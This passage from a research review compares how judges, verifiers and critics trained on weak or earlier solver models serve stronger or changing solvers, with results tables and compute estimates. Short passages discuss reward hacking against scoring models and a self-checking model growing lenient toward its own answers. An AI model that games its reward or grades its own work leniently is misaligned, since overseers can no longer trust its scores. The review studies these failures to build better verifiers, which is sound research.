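The weak group already included models from Google, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. Singh and colleagues never trained a judge on attempts by its own starting model, so each training set used three solvers. For the two judges that started from Mistral's models, both the weak and the strong examples came from Google, Alibaba and Meta models. For the Llama judge, both came from Google, Alibaba and Mistral models. Retraining therefore changed the solvers' strength and age but not the mix of developers. Training on weak solvers from three model families was not enough to prepare a judge for stronger models from those same families.

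The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues tested only the two judges that started from Mistral's models. Judges trained on weak solvers were 0.1 to 1.8 points less accurate on strong solvers' attempts, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. MMLU-Pro questions depend more on knowledge than on long reasoning, so solvers may differ less in how they go wrong. But the training sets were also much smaller, at 10,000 examples each.

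### Harder attempts or an outdated judge

A negative FutureProof score could mean that the judge has overfit to weak solvers, or that strong solvers' attempts are harder for any judge to assess. The second explanation accounts for most of the negative score. Before training, the three judges were already 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on strong solvers' attempts than on weak solvers' attempts, with an average gap of 3.5 points. After training on weak solvers, the average gap was 3.6 points. This training raised accuracy by 19.4 points on weak solvers' attempts and 19.3 points on strong solvers' attempts, so almost all of what the judges learned carried over to strong solvers.

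Verifiers are also worse at recognising strong solvers' wrong attempts, as Zhou and colleagues showed. This can make a verifier look less useful for a strong solver even if it is no less skilled. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to discard attempts it judged wrong, the accuracy gap between Gemma-2-9B and the stronger Gemma-2-27B shrank by 75.7%. GPT-4o hadn't been trained on either solver's attempts, so overfitting to the weaker solver can't explain why it helped that solver more. A critic's smaller gain with a strong solver is therefore not enough to show that the critic has overfitted to weaker ones.

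RefreshAdvantage controls for this difficulty because both judges grade the same attempts from strong solvers. It averaged 4.1 points across the nine comparisons. After retraining, eight of the nine judges were more accurate on strong solvers' attempts than on weak solvers', the reverse of the order before training. The retrained judges became slightly less accurate on weak solvers' attempts, so strong solvers' attempts don't seem to be better training data for every purpose.

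However, the strong test attempts came from the same solvers as the strong training examples. Some of the advantage may therefore come from familiarity with those particular models rather than with strong solvers in general. Qwen2.5-32B was in the strong group but supplied no training examples, so it could have served as a held-out solver.

The two effects of retraining give a rough guide to which attempts to collect if a researcher can afford only one kind. Suppose a fraction s of the attempts that a judge will see come from strong solvers. Training on strong solvers is better if

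s × (gain on strong attempts) > (1 − s) × (loss on weak attempts).

With SFT, the average gain was 1.1 points and the average loss 2.3, so strong training data is better only if more than about two-thirds of the attempts come from strong solvers. With DPO, the gain was 5.2 and the loss 0.4, which lowers the threshold to about 8%. With the combined method, it is about 9%. Each average covers only three judges, but the difference between SFT and the other two methods is large. SFT may benefit less because the judge sees only good explanations, while in DPO it also sees plausible explanations that led to the wrong verdict.

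### Continuing to train an older judge

As an alternative to retraining from scratch, Singh and colleagues also took the judges they had trained with DPO on weak solvers and trained each on the strong examples for one pass. This took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge.

| Judge | Attempts in the test | Weak only (%) | Weak, then strong (%) | Strong only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
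| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 39.41 | 40.07 | 39.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 33.94 | 37.22 | 40.91 |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.41 | 55.28 | 57.15 |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 54.86 | 54.84 | 59.15 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Weak | 68.56 | 66.83 | 66.30 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Strong | 65.36 | 66.08 | 69.73 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that continued training gives a more balanced judge. It narrowed the gap between each judge's accuracy on weak and strong attempts, from 1.6 to 5.5 points before to 0.4 to 2.9 after. But for the two Mistral-based judges, this was mostly because they got worse on weak attempts. Only the Llama judge improved much on strong ones. The paper's text describes the remaining advantage of a new judge as close to zero for both Mistral-based judges, but it is 4.3 and 3.7 points according to the listed accuracies. A new judge trained only on strong solvers had the highest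 average accuracy across weak and strong attempts in all three cases.

Continued training may have been too brief, since these judges saw each strong example once and the new judges saw it three times. The update also used a β value that kept each judge close to its earlier version. With a looser setting, the Llama judge improved a little more on strong attempts, but the other two became less accurate on them than they were before the update.

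None of these judges was trained on weak and strong solvers together. The closest equivalent to a solver pool would be a judge trained on 35,000 examples from each group, which keeps the total at 70,000. If it nearly matched the strong-only judge on strong attempts and the weak-only judge on weak ones, mixing strengths would be an easy improvement. Continued training doesn't test mixing, because the judge may forget the weak examples while it learns from the strong ones.

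New problems affected the judges about as much as new solvers did. The accuracy of judges trained with DPO or the combined method fell by an average of 6.0 points when they moved from training problems to unfamiliar ones, with fresh attempts from the same solvers. The unfamiliar problems were hardly more difficult, since the untrained judges' accuracies on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points. For comparison, retraining these judges on strong solvers added 5.5 points on average. Collecting attempts from more solvers could therefore be a poor use of a fixed budget if it means covering fewer problems.

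### Verifiers that helped stronger solvers

Earlier studies reached more optimistic conclusions about training on weak solvers. In one of them, *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier on solutions by PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2. They labelled each step with how often PaLM 2-S completed the solution correctly from there, a method they call MiPS. The verifier then chose among several complete solutions from PaLM 2-S, the larger PaLM 2-L or GPT-3.5. The tasks were school mathematics problems from GSM8K and short Python programs from MBPP. For MBPP, the table uses the verifier's scores for only the last three steps, which worked best.

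| Task | Solver | Single attempt (%) | Verifier's choice (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-S (training solver) | 61.6 | 90.5 | 75% |
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | 80.7 | 92.6 | 62% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 89.1 | 60% |
| MBPP | PaLM 2-S (training solver) | 41.7 | 57.8 | 28% |
| MBPP | PaLM 2-L | 42.4 | 57.4 | 26% |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 6% |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the verifier had not learned anything too specific to PaLM 2-S. The GSM8K results support this conclusion fairly well, although majority voting alone achieves much of the improvement. The verifier beat majority voting by 11.8 points for its training solver, 3.2 for PaLM 2-L and 2.9 for GPT-3.5.

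On MBPP, the verifier transferred almost perfectly to PaLM 2-L, but that model was barely better at the task than PaLM 2-S. The verifier improved the score of GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, by only 2 points. Strength may not be the reason, since GPT-3.5 also came from another developer and its repeated attempts might have been too similar for the verifier to have much to choose from.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested transfer to a stronger solver more directly. Their method, ER-PRM, also labels a step by finishing the solution several times, but it gives extra weight to successes. If a fraction p of the continuations succeed, the label is

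(1/η) ln(1 − p + p e^η).

When η is close to zero, the label is just p. As η grows, the label approaches 1 for any step from which the solver ever succeeds. With η = 10, the value used for the test below, the earlier example's labels of 0.75 for a strong solver and 0.25 for a weak one would become 0.97 and 0.86. These labels should carry over better between solvers, as long as the weaker one succeeds at least once. If it never does, the label is still 0, even if a stronger solver would often succeed from that step.

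Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained scoring models on solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and used them to choose among solutions by a stronger model, OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B. The stronger model solved 66.2% of MATH-500 problems in a single attempt.

| Solutions to choose from | ER-PRM labels (%) | Average success, p (%) | Any success counts as 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
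| 8 | 70.4 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| 16 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| 32 | 70.3 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 68.8 |

All three scoring models helped, but the gains stopped after 8 or 16 solutions. A larger set is more likely to contain a right answer, but also a wrong one that the scoring model overrates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking. In a similar test with another solver, they suggest the scoring model underrates steps that the weak solver couldn't finish but a stronger one could.

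That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also saw reward hacking when DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct used a model trained on its own solutions to choose among them. A 1-billion-parameter scoring model also got slightly worse when the number of solutions rose from 16 to 64, even though they came from the solver it was trained on. The amount of training data matters too. Shum and colleagues found that coding verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could get worse as the number of candidates grew, even though the attempts came from several solvers. Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally improved.

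ER-PRM beat average-success labels both when the training and test solvers differed and when they were the same. Its lead is consistent with its labels depending less on the solver, but it isn't specific to transfer between solvers.

These results are consistent with those of Singh and colleagues. Training on weak solvers' attempts improved their judges' performance on strong solvers by 19.3 points on average, and retraining on strong solvers added another 4.1. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a matching verifier on the stronger solver's solutions, so their studies could detect only the first gain. Weak solvers' attempts are useful data for training judges of strong solvers, but probably not the best data.

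Relying on an older solver may harm written critiques more than it harms a judge's accuracy, based on how much more a new critic helped Polezhaev and colleagues' further-trained solver. But critique gains can't be compared directly with a judge's accuracy.

### Mixing several stages of one solver

A researcher who trains a solver already has a pool of solvers, because every saved checkpoint can supply attempts. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier on attempts from three stages of one solver. In each round, the solver attempted every training problem 16 times. The researchers added its correct solutions to the training data for the next version of the solver, and all its solutions to the verifier's training data. The final verifier therefore learned from early mistakes as well as the subtler ones that remained after training.

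For comparison, Hosseini and colleagues took all 48 attempts per problem from the first version of the solver. The three-round method did better on mathematics and code with both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. But it also produced a better solver, which gave its verifier better solutions to choose from. A fair test would have both verifiers rank the same solutions.

On MBPP, each new version of the verifier improved final accuracy more than each new version of the solver did, which suggests that the verifier's training data mattered. However, each new verifier had learned from 16 more attempts per problem than the last, so the improvement could reflect the quantity of data as well as its variety. A fourth round added only 0.3 points.

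*V-STaR* has this problem, as does any method that keeps adding data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies models that learn to score answers from people's preferences while the solver goes through several rounds of training. One of its designs avoids the problem by keeping the scoring model's training set the same size in every round and including a sample from each round so far. With three rounds and 30,000 examples, each round could contribute 10,000. A critic trained this way could be compared directly with one trained on 30,000 examples from the latest checkpoint alone.

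In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of this kind, keeping the training set the same size. Their scoring model learned from 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, all by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored each step by how much more likely the trained model was to write it than a reference model was, so it needed labels only for whole solutions. They then replaced four of the eight solutions with ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Base, the version of the model before instruction tuning. The table shows the average accuracy across three settings, in which the scoring model chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions.

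| Solver | Single attempt (%) | Eight instruct solutions (%) | Four instruct and four base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.6 | 23.9 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.6 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 63.2 | 71.7 | 72.3 |

Mixing the two stages brought no overall gain. The nine scores behind the table average 50.4% without the base model's solutions and 49.9% with them. The paper reports these averages as 49.3% and 48.7%, but the difference is about the same. The slight improvement for the 70-billion-parameter solver is about three problems out of 500.

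This is evidence against adding an earlier checkpoint just for variety, though it covers only one pair of models. Instruction tuning can greatly change a model's style, as Sun and colleagues' classifier showed with Qwen2.5-7B. The base model's solutions therefore probably looked different, but they may not have contained many new kinds of mistake. The base model is also an earlier stage of the solver, whereas Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger solver would be the useful addition. Yuan and colleagues' original scoring model already helped the much stronger 70-billion-parameter solver, whose accuracy rose from 63.2% to 72.2% with 64 solutions to choose from.

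Removing near-duplicate solutions didn't help either. It lowered the average of the nine scores from 50.4% to 48.2%, but it left less training data. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained on a similar amount of data scored about the same, so the repeated solutions seem to have been roughly as useful as the others.

Outputs from old checkpoints are least likely to be enough for training a verifier when the solver trains against that verifier. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) includes a toy task where a solver must produce a hidden sequence of numbers. The paper measures a verifier's accuracy on the solver's outputs before and after reinforcement learning, and finds that it is poor afterwards. Training can push a solver towards outputs that the verifier wrongly scores highly, and these may be rare or absent in the outputs of every earlier checkpoint.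 A fixed dataset can't include them in advance, which is one reason to update a critic while its solver trains.

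## Keeping a critic matched to a solver that is still learning

A critic can go out of date because its solver keeps changing. Early in training, a coding solver may often fail to handle empty inputs, so the critic learns to mention them. Later the solver handles them without the reminder, and its remaining mistakes, such as using an algorithm that is too slow for large inputs, are ones the critic has rarely seen. The solver may also be able to use advice that was once too hard for it. For example, the early solver might have broken working code when advised to choose a faster algorithm, but the later one can make the change.

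*No More Stale Feedback* calls this problem critic staleness. The researchers tested whether a solver's mistakes shift during training by using a 4-billion-parameter solver. They took three neighbouring checkpoints from each of the early, middle and late phases of its training and ran them on the same test tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of each failure, and the researchers plotted the diagnoses so that similar ones lay close together. In online shopping and web search, each phase had its own cluster of failures. In household and science tasks, the phases overlapped more, so some mistakes persisted. The plots fit the idea that training changes which mistakes are most common, though they don't measure how far the failures moved.

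### Updating the critic and the solver together

The paper's remedy, ECHO, trains both models in one loop.

1. The solver attempts a task, and an outside scorer gives the attempt a score, s₀, from 0 to 1.
2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques.
3. The solver tries the task again once per critique. It sees the task and the critique, but not its first attempt.
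4. The scorer gives each new attempt a score, s₁.
5. GRPO updates the solver to favour the new attempts that scored best in the group.
6. GRPO also updates the critic, on the same batch, to favour the critiques that led to the largest gains.

The two updates are linked because the same new attempts train the solver and test the critic. When the solver improves, the critic's next batch contains the improved solver's mistakes.

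The critic's reward is not the plain difference s₁ − s₀ but

ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)], with η = 0.1.

This gives more credit for improving work that is already good. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. But GRPO removes part of this effect, because s₀ and the overall scale drop out when it compares critiques of the same attempt. Within a group, differences near the top of the scale still get extra weight. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 makes up 20% of the range in plain scores and 39% after the logarithm. With pass-or-fail scores, the formula changes nothing. On the two benchmarks with graded scores, replacing it with the plain difference lowered the 4-billion-parameter solver's scores by 3.3 and 4.3 points.

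The main comparison is between ordinary GRPO without a critic, ECHO with a frozen critic, and full ECHO. WebShop simulates an online shop, ALFWorld simulates a household in text, SciWorld simulates a laboratory, and DeepSearch is a question-answering task that requires searching.

| Solver | Critic during training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
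| Qwen3-4B | None | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Frozen | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Updated | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Updated | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 | 79.0 |

Updating the critic instead of freezing it raised scores by an average of 8.3 points for the smaller solver and 6.0 for the larger. (The paper gives 9.25 for the smaller solver, which doesn't match its own rows.) Much of this gain comes from SciWorld, where both solvers scored about 10 points lower with the frozen critic than with no critic. In the other environments, the frozen critic was better than no critic in five of six cases. Freezing the critic hurt both solvers least in ALFWorld, although the paper's text describes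 that environment as badly affected.

The frozen critic seems to have been the untrained starting model, since the paper describes no critic training before the run. If so, the comparison shows that training a critic helps, but not that a trained critic goes stale as the solver changes. On WebShop, the frozen critic looked strong early on and fell behind later. Staleness could produce this pattern, but so could continued improvement in the updated critic. Training a critic for the first third of the run and then freezing it would distinguish these explanations.

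Polezhaev and colleagues had trained both of their critics, so a lack of training can't explain why the old critic's gain was much smaller with the further-trained solver. The old critic led by about 1 point with Wikipedia search, but that lead could be noise, since each critic's gain there had a standard error of more than 1.6.

ECHO's updated critic gave more specific advice as the solver improved. On WebShop, Gemini 2.5 Pro classed 62% of critiques as general guidance early in training and 9% late in training, while the share that pinpointed a particular error or decision rose from 13% to 42%. The shift on SciWorld was similar. Excluding unclear cases, the solver's new attempts also fixed the problem named in the critique more often, about 75% of the time early in training and at least 90% later. Some of that improvement must come from the solver's own training, which rewards good use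 of critiques, so the solver and critic were adapting to each other.

Critiques helped more in the late phase than in the early phase. In the early phase, new attempts on WebShop gained 5.7 points more with a critique than without one. In the late phase, this advantage was 7.3 points. On SciWorld, it grew from 2.5 to 3.4 points.

### Advice that a solver can carry out

It isn't enough for a critic to track a solver's mistakes if the solver can't act on the advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tested this with untrained models on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark in which a model scores writing. One experiment used the same first attempt and solver but a larger critic. Another used the same first attempt and critique but had a larger solver revise. The table shows the range of score changes, all on 10-point scales.

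| Change | Rated quality of critique | How closely the solver followed it | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same solver (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger solver, same critique (4 comparisons) | No change | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the solver followed them no more closely and gained little. Larger solvers gained about four times as much from a fixed critique. Part of that gain didn't come from the critique, though, because a large model would probably improve a small model's draft without one. The experiment didn't test that case, so the figures for how closely the solver followed the critique are better evidence.

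One pair of critiques shows how a higher-rated critique can be less useful. An 8-billion-parameter solver wrote a martial-arts story about calligraphy. An 8-billion-parameter critic asked for local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the solver made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic asked for a redesign that tied together the symbolism, the villain's motives, the climax and the dialogue, but the solver adopted only scattered pieces of it. The larger critic's critique scored 9.00 for quality, compared with 8.33 for the smaller critic's, but the solver scored only 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's. The researchers picked this case because it showed the pattern, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

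### TAISCORE and three rounds of training

TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), the paper's reward for the critic, is meant to catch this kind of failure. A judge, gpt-oss-120B, sees the critique and the revision together. It checks that the critique found a real weakness and that following it helped, and also that the critique and the revision still fit the original task. It then gives one overall score from 1 to 10, and only that score becomes the critic's reward.

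A critic rewarded through a judge may learn that judge's preferences. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different developer, rescored 800 revisions using the same instructions. The two judges agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that both ranked without a tie. That agreement is respectable for comparing critiques within a group, but some rewards may still reflect one judge's preferences.

A second check gave each draft a critique written for a different task. The TAISCORE critic's gain fell from 2.78 points to 0.55, less than the solver gained by revising with no critique. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, not just the prompt to try again.

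The full method alternates between the two models for three rounds, with Qwen3-8B in both roles at the start. In each round:

1. The solver stays fixed while GRPO trains the critic on 2,000 tasks, with four critiques per attempt.
2. The solver revises its attempts at another set of tasks using the adapted critic's advice.
3. A judge that can't see the critiques picks out revisions that beat the first attempt.
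4. DPO trains the solver on 2,000 of these pairs, so that it learns to write something closer to the revision straight away.

The final scores are for the solver's first attempts, without a critic. The solver started at 72.33 on WritingBench. Training the critic once and then the solver once raised its score to 75.96, and three alternating rounds on the same total amount of data raised it to 76.72. Human readers preferred the three-round solver's writing on 36 of 50 tasks and the one-round solver's on 5, a clearer difference than one might expect from the 0.76-point gap.

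But the extra 0.76 points may come from how the solver was trained rather than from keeping the critic up to date. In the alternating version, the solver also learned in three steps, each time from fresh attempts by its latest version, which can improve DPO on its own. The paper doesn't include a run with three solver updates and an unchanging critic, which would separate the two effects.

### Matching a critic to one solver

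The most direct evidence on matching comes from the same paper, which tested three critics fitted to different solvers. All three critics started from Qwen3-8B, which was also the target solver they then helped train. The table also includes two results from the main experiment for comparison.

| Critic that helped build the training data | Target solver's WritingBench score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
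| None (before training) | 72.33 | – |
| Fitted to Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 | +2.29 |
| Fitted to Qwen3-4B | 75.08 | +2.75 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | +3.08 |
| Fitted to Qwen3-8B | 75.96 | +3.63 |
| Refitted to Qwen3-8B over three rounds | 76.72 | +4.39 |

Critics fitted to the wrong solver still achieved 63% and 76% of the matched critic's gain, and matching added the remaining 0.88 to 1.34 points. This order is as expected, since the other Qwen model is closer to the target than the Llama model is. It is hard to know whether model family or size matters more, because the Llama solver was also the smallest.

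The claim that most of the gain transferred needs some care, because the table has no row for an untrained Qwen3-8B critic, which would presumably have produced some useful training pairs. The two mismatched critics also did worse than an untrained model many times their size. It isn't clear how much of the 2.29 and 2.75 points came from critic training that carried over and how much came from skills the critic already had.

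This test did not include a critic trained against a pool of solvers. The matched critic outperformed critics trained against one other solver each, but these are weaker baselines than a critic trained against several, so the test does not show that a matched critic would outperform a pool-trained one. It would have been informative to train two more critics with the same budget, one with its training split evenly among all three solvers and one with its training split between the Llama model and Qwen3-4B, leaving out the target.

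### A frozen critic that still helped

A fixed critic can support a changing solver for quite a while, at least if the critic starts out good. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model that gives a verdict and written feedback on mathematics solutions. They call it a verifier, but it is also a critic because the solver acts on its feedback.

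Flaws are easier to find with a correct solution to compare against, so the training method shows one copy of the model the reference solution and has it write feedback on an attempt. A second copy, which doesn't see the reference, learns to give the same feedback on the same attempt and is also rewarded for the right verdict. Only the second copy runs at test time.

Wu and Raghunathan then froze this verifier and used it to train a solver, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The solver attempted each problem, revised its answer over several rounds of feedback, and earned a reward if its final answer matched the answer key. On problems that the original model had never solved in 32 tries, the solver's first attempts improved from 10.7% to 14.7% correct. On problems that the original model had solved less than a fifth of the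 time, they improved from 36.7% to 47.7%. Continuing ordinary training for the same number of steps did not improve the solver's accuracy.

A critic that changes with the solver can still help less than a frozen one that was trained to give feedback. In one variant, the solver wrote its own feedback without being trained to do so, which meant the source of advice changed with the solver at every step. Averaged over the two sets of problems, this solver's first attempts were almost as good as those of the solver trained with the frozen verifier, at 29.8% compared with 31.2%. After 20 rounds of feedback at test time, however, it reached 39.4%, while the solver trained with the frozen verifier reached 43.3%.

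These results don't contradict ECHO's. Wu and Raghunathan's verifier appears to have learned from the same solver it later helped, so it started out well matched, and the solver trained with it only once. ECHO's frozen critic had probably never been trained. Nobody refitted the verifier to the improved solver, so we don't know what an update would have added.

The experiment also shows a solver adapting to its critic. Before training with feedback, the solver gained less from revising than from making fresh attempts and having the verifier choose one, but after training, revising worked better. Some of the benefit of training two models together may therefore come from the solver learning to use feedback, which it could also do with a frozen critic.

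Freezing the critic is riskier when its verdicts shape what the solver learns. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trains solvers using a model's verdicts. A frozen verifier made more errors as the solver improved, and freezing it lowered the solver's results on all five benchmarks. Wu and Raghunathan's solver was instead trained against an answer key, so bad feedback could waste an attempt but couldn't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

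### Specialist or generalist

The case for a specialist critic is fairly strong when training a single solver. The critic needs to help only that solver, fresh attempts are always available, and the critic that learned from the solver's current version did better in every direct comparison on the solver's own task. The case for a generalist is that most solvers aren't available for this kind of training, and new ones keep arriving.

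Evidence for generalist critics comes mostly from critics that trained with one cheap solver and then helped a stronger one. Asawa and colleagues trained a critic to make a coding agent finish in fewer steps. It cut 4.7 steps per task for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the solver it trained with, and 5.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, without lowering either model's success rate. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, advice given before the first attempt added 12.7 points for GPT-4o mini but only 1.6 for GPT-5, which already had most of the information in the advice. Asawa and colleagues expect that training with the stronger solver would work better, but they didn't test it.

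Polezhaev and colleagues' critics could even help a new solver on a new task, though not reliably. A critic trained with a 4-billion-parameter solver on questions about Wikipedia raised a 27-billion-parameter solver's success on simulated retail customer service from 50.3% to 58.1%. Another critic, trained with supplied passages instead of Wikipedia search, gave a similar boost on customer service but lowered the same solver's success on a web-search benchmark from 48.8% to 44.5%.

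The loss from a mismatch varies widely. In the writing test, a critic fitted to another solver lost between a quarter and a little over a third of the matched critic's gain. In Polezhaev and colleagues' test with supplied passages, the old critic lost 86% of it. The likely reason is that their solver had since trained on the task the critic had learned to help with, so it already knew much of what the old critic could teach. If so, a critic becomes outdated faster when its solver trains on the critic's own subject than when the solver merely differs in size or family. Two experiments on different kinds of task are weak evidence for that rule, but it would be easy to test.

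None of these results compares a specialist critic with a true generalist. The specialists beat critics fitted to one other solver, and the generalists were not compared with a matched critic.

### Variety along a single path

A critic that follows one solver through training sees a changing mix of mistakes. Early on, the solver may misread instructions, and by the end it may make only rare slips in long plans. But the critic trains against only one version at a time, and every version descends from the same starting model, so the critic may never see mistakes typical of another model family.

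The path can also preserve the critic's blind spots. Suppose the solver keeps making an error that the critic never diagnoses. All eight new attempts fail, so neither model learns from them. A different solver might need only a hint to fix the same error, so some of its attempts would succeed and the critic would learn which hint worked. This is a reason to train with a second solver even when the critic will serve only one, though no experiment has tested this.

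Keeping earlier versions of the solver in the mix is a cheaper step, and a simple sampling rule comes from game-playing agents. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) picks the latest checkpoint as the opponent with probability p and otherwise picks one of the earlier ones at random. With K checkpoints, each earlier one has probability

(1 − p) / (K − 1).

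If p is the share of a critic's practice that comes from the current version of the solver, then with five checkpoints and p = 0.6, the current version would supply 60% of the practice and each earlier version 10%. Raising p keeps the critic better matched to the current solver, but leaves it less practice on earlier versions to preserve its older skills.

A critic may need help keeping the skills that weaker solvers rely on. By the end of ECHO's training on WebShop, general guidance had shrunk to 9% of critiques, so the final critic might be bad at helping a solver early in training. Running it with the solver's first checkpoint would test this. Judges retrained on strong solvers lost only about a point on weak ones, which suggests forgetting may be mild, but the same may not be true of critics that write advice. Earlier solver checkpoints wouldn't help much with blind spots, since they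 come from the same training run.

Old data can also keep a verifier from becoming too lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model both solves problems and checks the answers, and training can make it more lenient towards its own work. Part of the remedy is to train it on labelled and stored examples alongside new ones. A critic whose reward comes from a judge could drift in a similar way, and testing it on a fixed set of attempts with known faults would help reveal the drift.

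Pairing the newest critic with the newest opponent isn't always the best way to practise. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to judge whether steps in a mathematical solution were right, against an opponent that turned correct steps into subtly wrong ones. After one round, the critic scored 76.8%. In the second round, the newest opponent fooled the newest critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the score to 72.0%. The same opponent fooled the earlier critic 32.5% of the time, and training on those games raised the score to 77.7%. Both versions also included first-round data, so the result supports evenly matched practice rather than keeping old data. It also concerns verdicts on deliberately planted errors, which may differ from the errors a solver makes naturally.

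Designers must also choose how often to refit the critic. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates fixed blocks of training for a solver and a verifier. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) checks how well its scoring model ranks the solver's newest outputs and trains it for longer if the ranking is too poor. A similar check for written advice couldn't rely on the critique gain alone, because that also falls when the solver has fewer mistakes left to fix. The share of wrong attempts that the critic helps to repair would be a better sign of when to refit, though it may also fall because the remaining mistakes are harder.

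One compromise is to train a critic on a broad pool and then adapt it briefly to the solver it will serve. No study has tested this for written critiques. The adaptation step seems to need little data, since each round in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* used only 2,000 tasks, but that critic had never trained on a pool. For judges, brief further training on stronger solvers gave mixed results. A fair test could train three critics on 6,000 tasks each, one entirely with the target solver, one entirely with a pool that excludes it, and one with the pool for 4,000 tasks and then the target for 2,000. A fourth critic could be trained on the pool and told which solver it is advising, which might give some of the same benefit without a separate adaptation step.

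## What a pool costs in compute

Training a critic takes a lot of compute when the solvers are large, because the solver has to write a revision for every critique. Each attempt used in training uses compute for the solver's first attempt, the critic's critiques, the solver's revisions, the checks on those revisions, and the update to the critic's weights. Researchers can store and reuse a frozen solver's first attempts, but not its revisions, because each revision responds to a particular critique and the critic keeps writing new ones.

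### A worked example

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. If a critic with 8 billion parameters (8B) writes eight critiques of 500 tokens each, they cost

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 4,000 = 6.4 × 10¹³ operations,

or 64 trillion. Eight revisions of 2,000 tokens each cost 2.56 × 10¹⁴ operations with an 8B solver, 1.02 × 10¹⁵ with a 32B solver and 2.24 × 10¹⁵ with a 70B solver. Updating the critic takes about six operations per parameter per token, because training also works backwards through the network. The table assumes that a first attempt is as long as a revision, and leaves out checking.

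| Cost per attempt (trillions of operations) | 8B solver | 32B solver | 70B solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 32 | 128 | 280 |
| Eight critiques | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Eight revisions | 256 | 1,024 | 2,240 |
| Critic's update | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| Total | 544 | 1,408 | 2,776 |

In a pool that uses the 8B, 32B and 70B solvers equally, the average revision takes about 4.6 times as much compute as one from the 8B solver. If the 8B solver supplies 80% of the attempts, the 32B solver 15% and the 70B solver 5%, the average revision takes about 1.8 times as much. Total compute rises less, to 2.9 and 1.4 times the total with only the 8B solver, because the critic uses the same amount whichever solver it critiques.

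Large solvers can be less compute-efficient than these totals suggest, because the critic learns only from groups that mix successes and failures. If the 8B solver's revisions succeed half the time, about 99% of its groups are mixed. If the 70B solver's revisions succeed 95% of the time, only 34% of its groups are. An attempt by the 70B solver takes about 5 times as much compute as one by the 8B solver, so at these success rates each mixed group takes about 15 times as much.

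The example also leaves out the problem and the first attempt, which the critic's update has to process along with the critiques. If the problem and attempt total 2,500 tokens and the software processes them again for each critique, the update takes 1,152 trillion operations instead of 192 trillion, more than the 32B solver's revisions take. Processing the shared text once would reduce this to 312 trillion. *AgentJet* (2026), a training system for agents, merges repeated text in a similar way, which made updates 6.25 times faster on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps.

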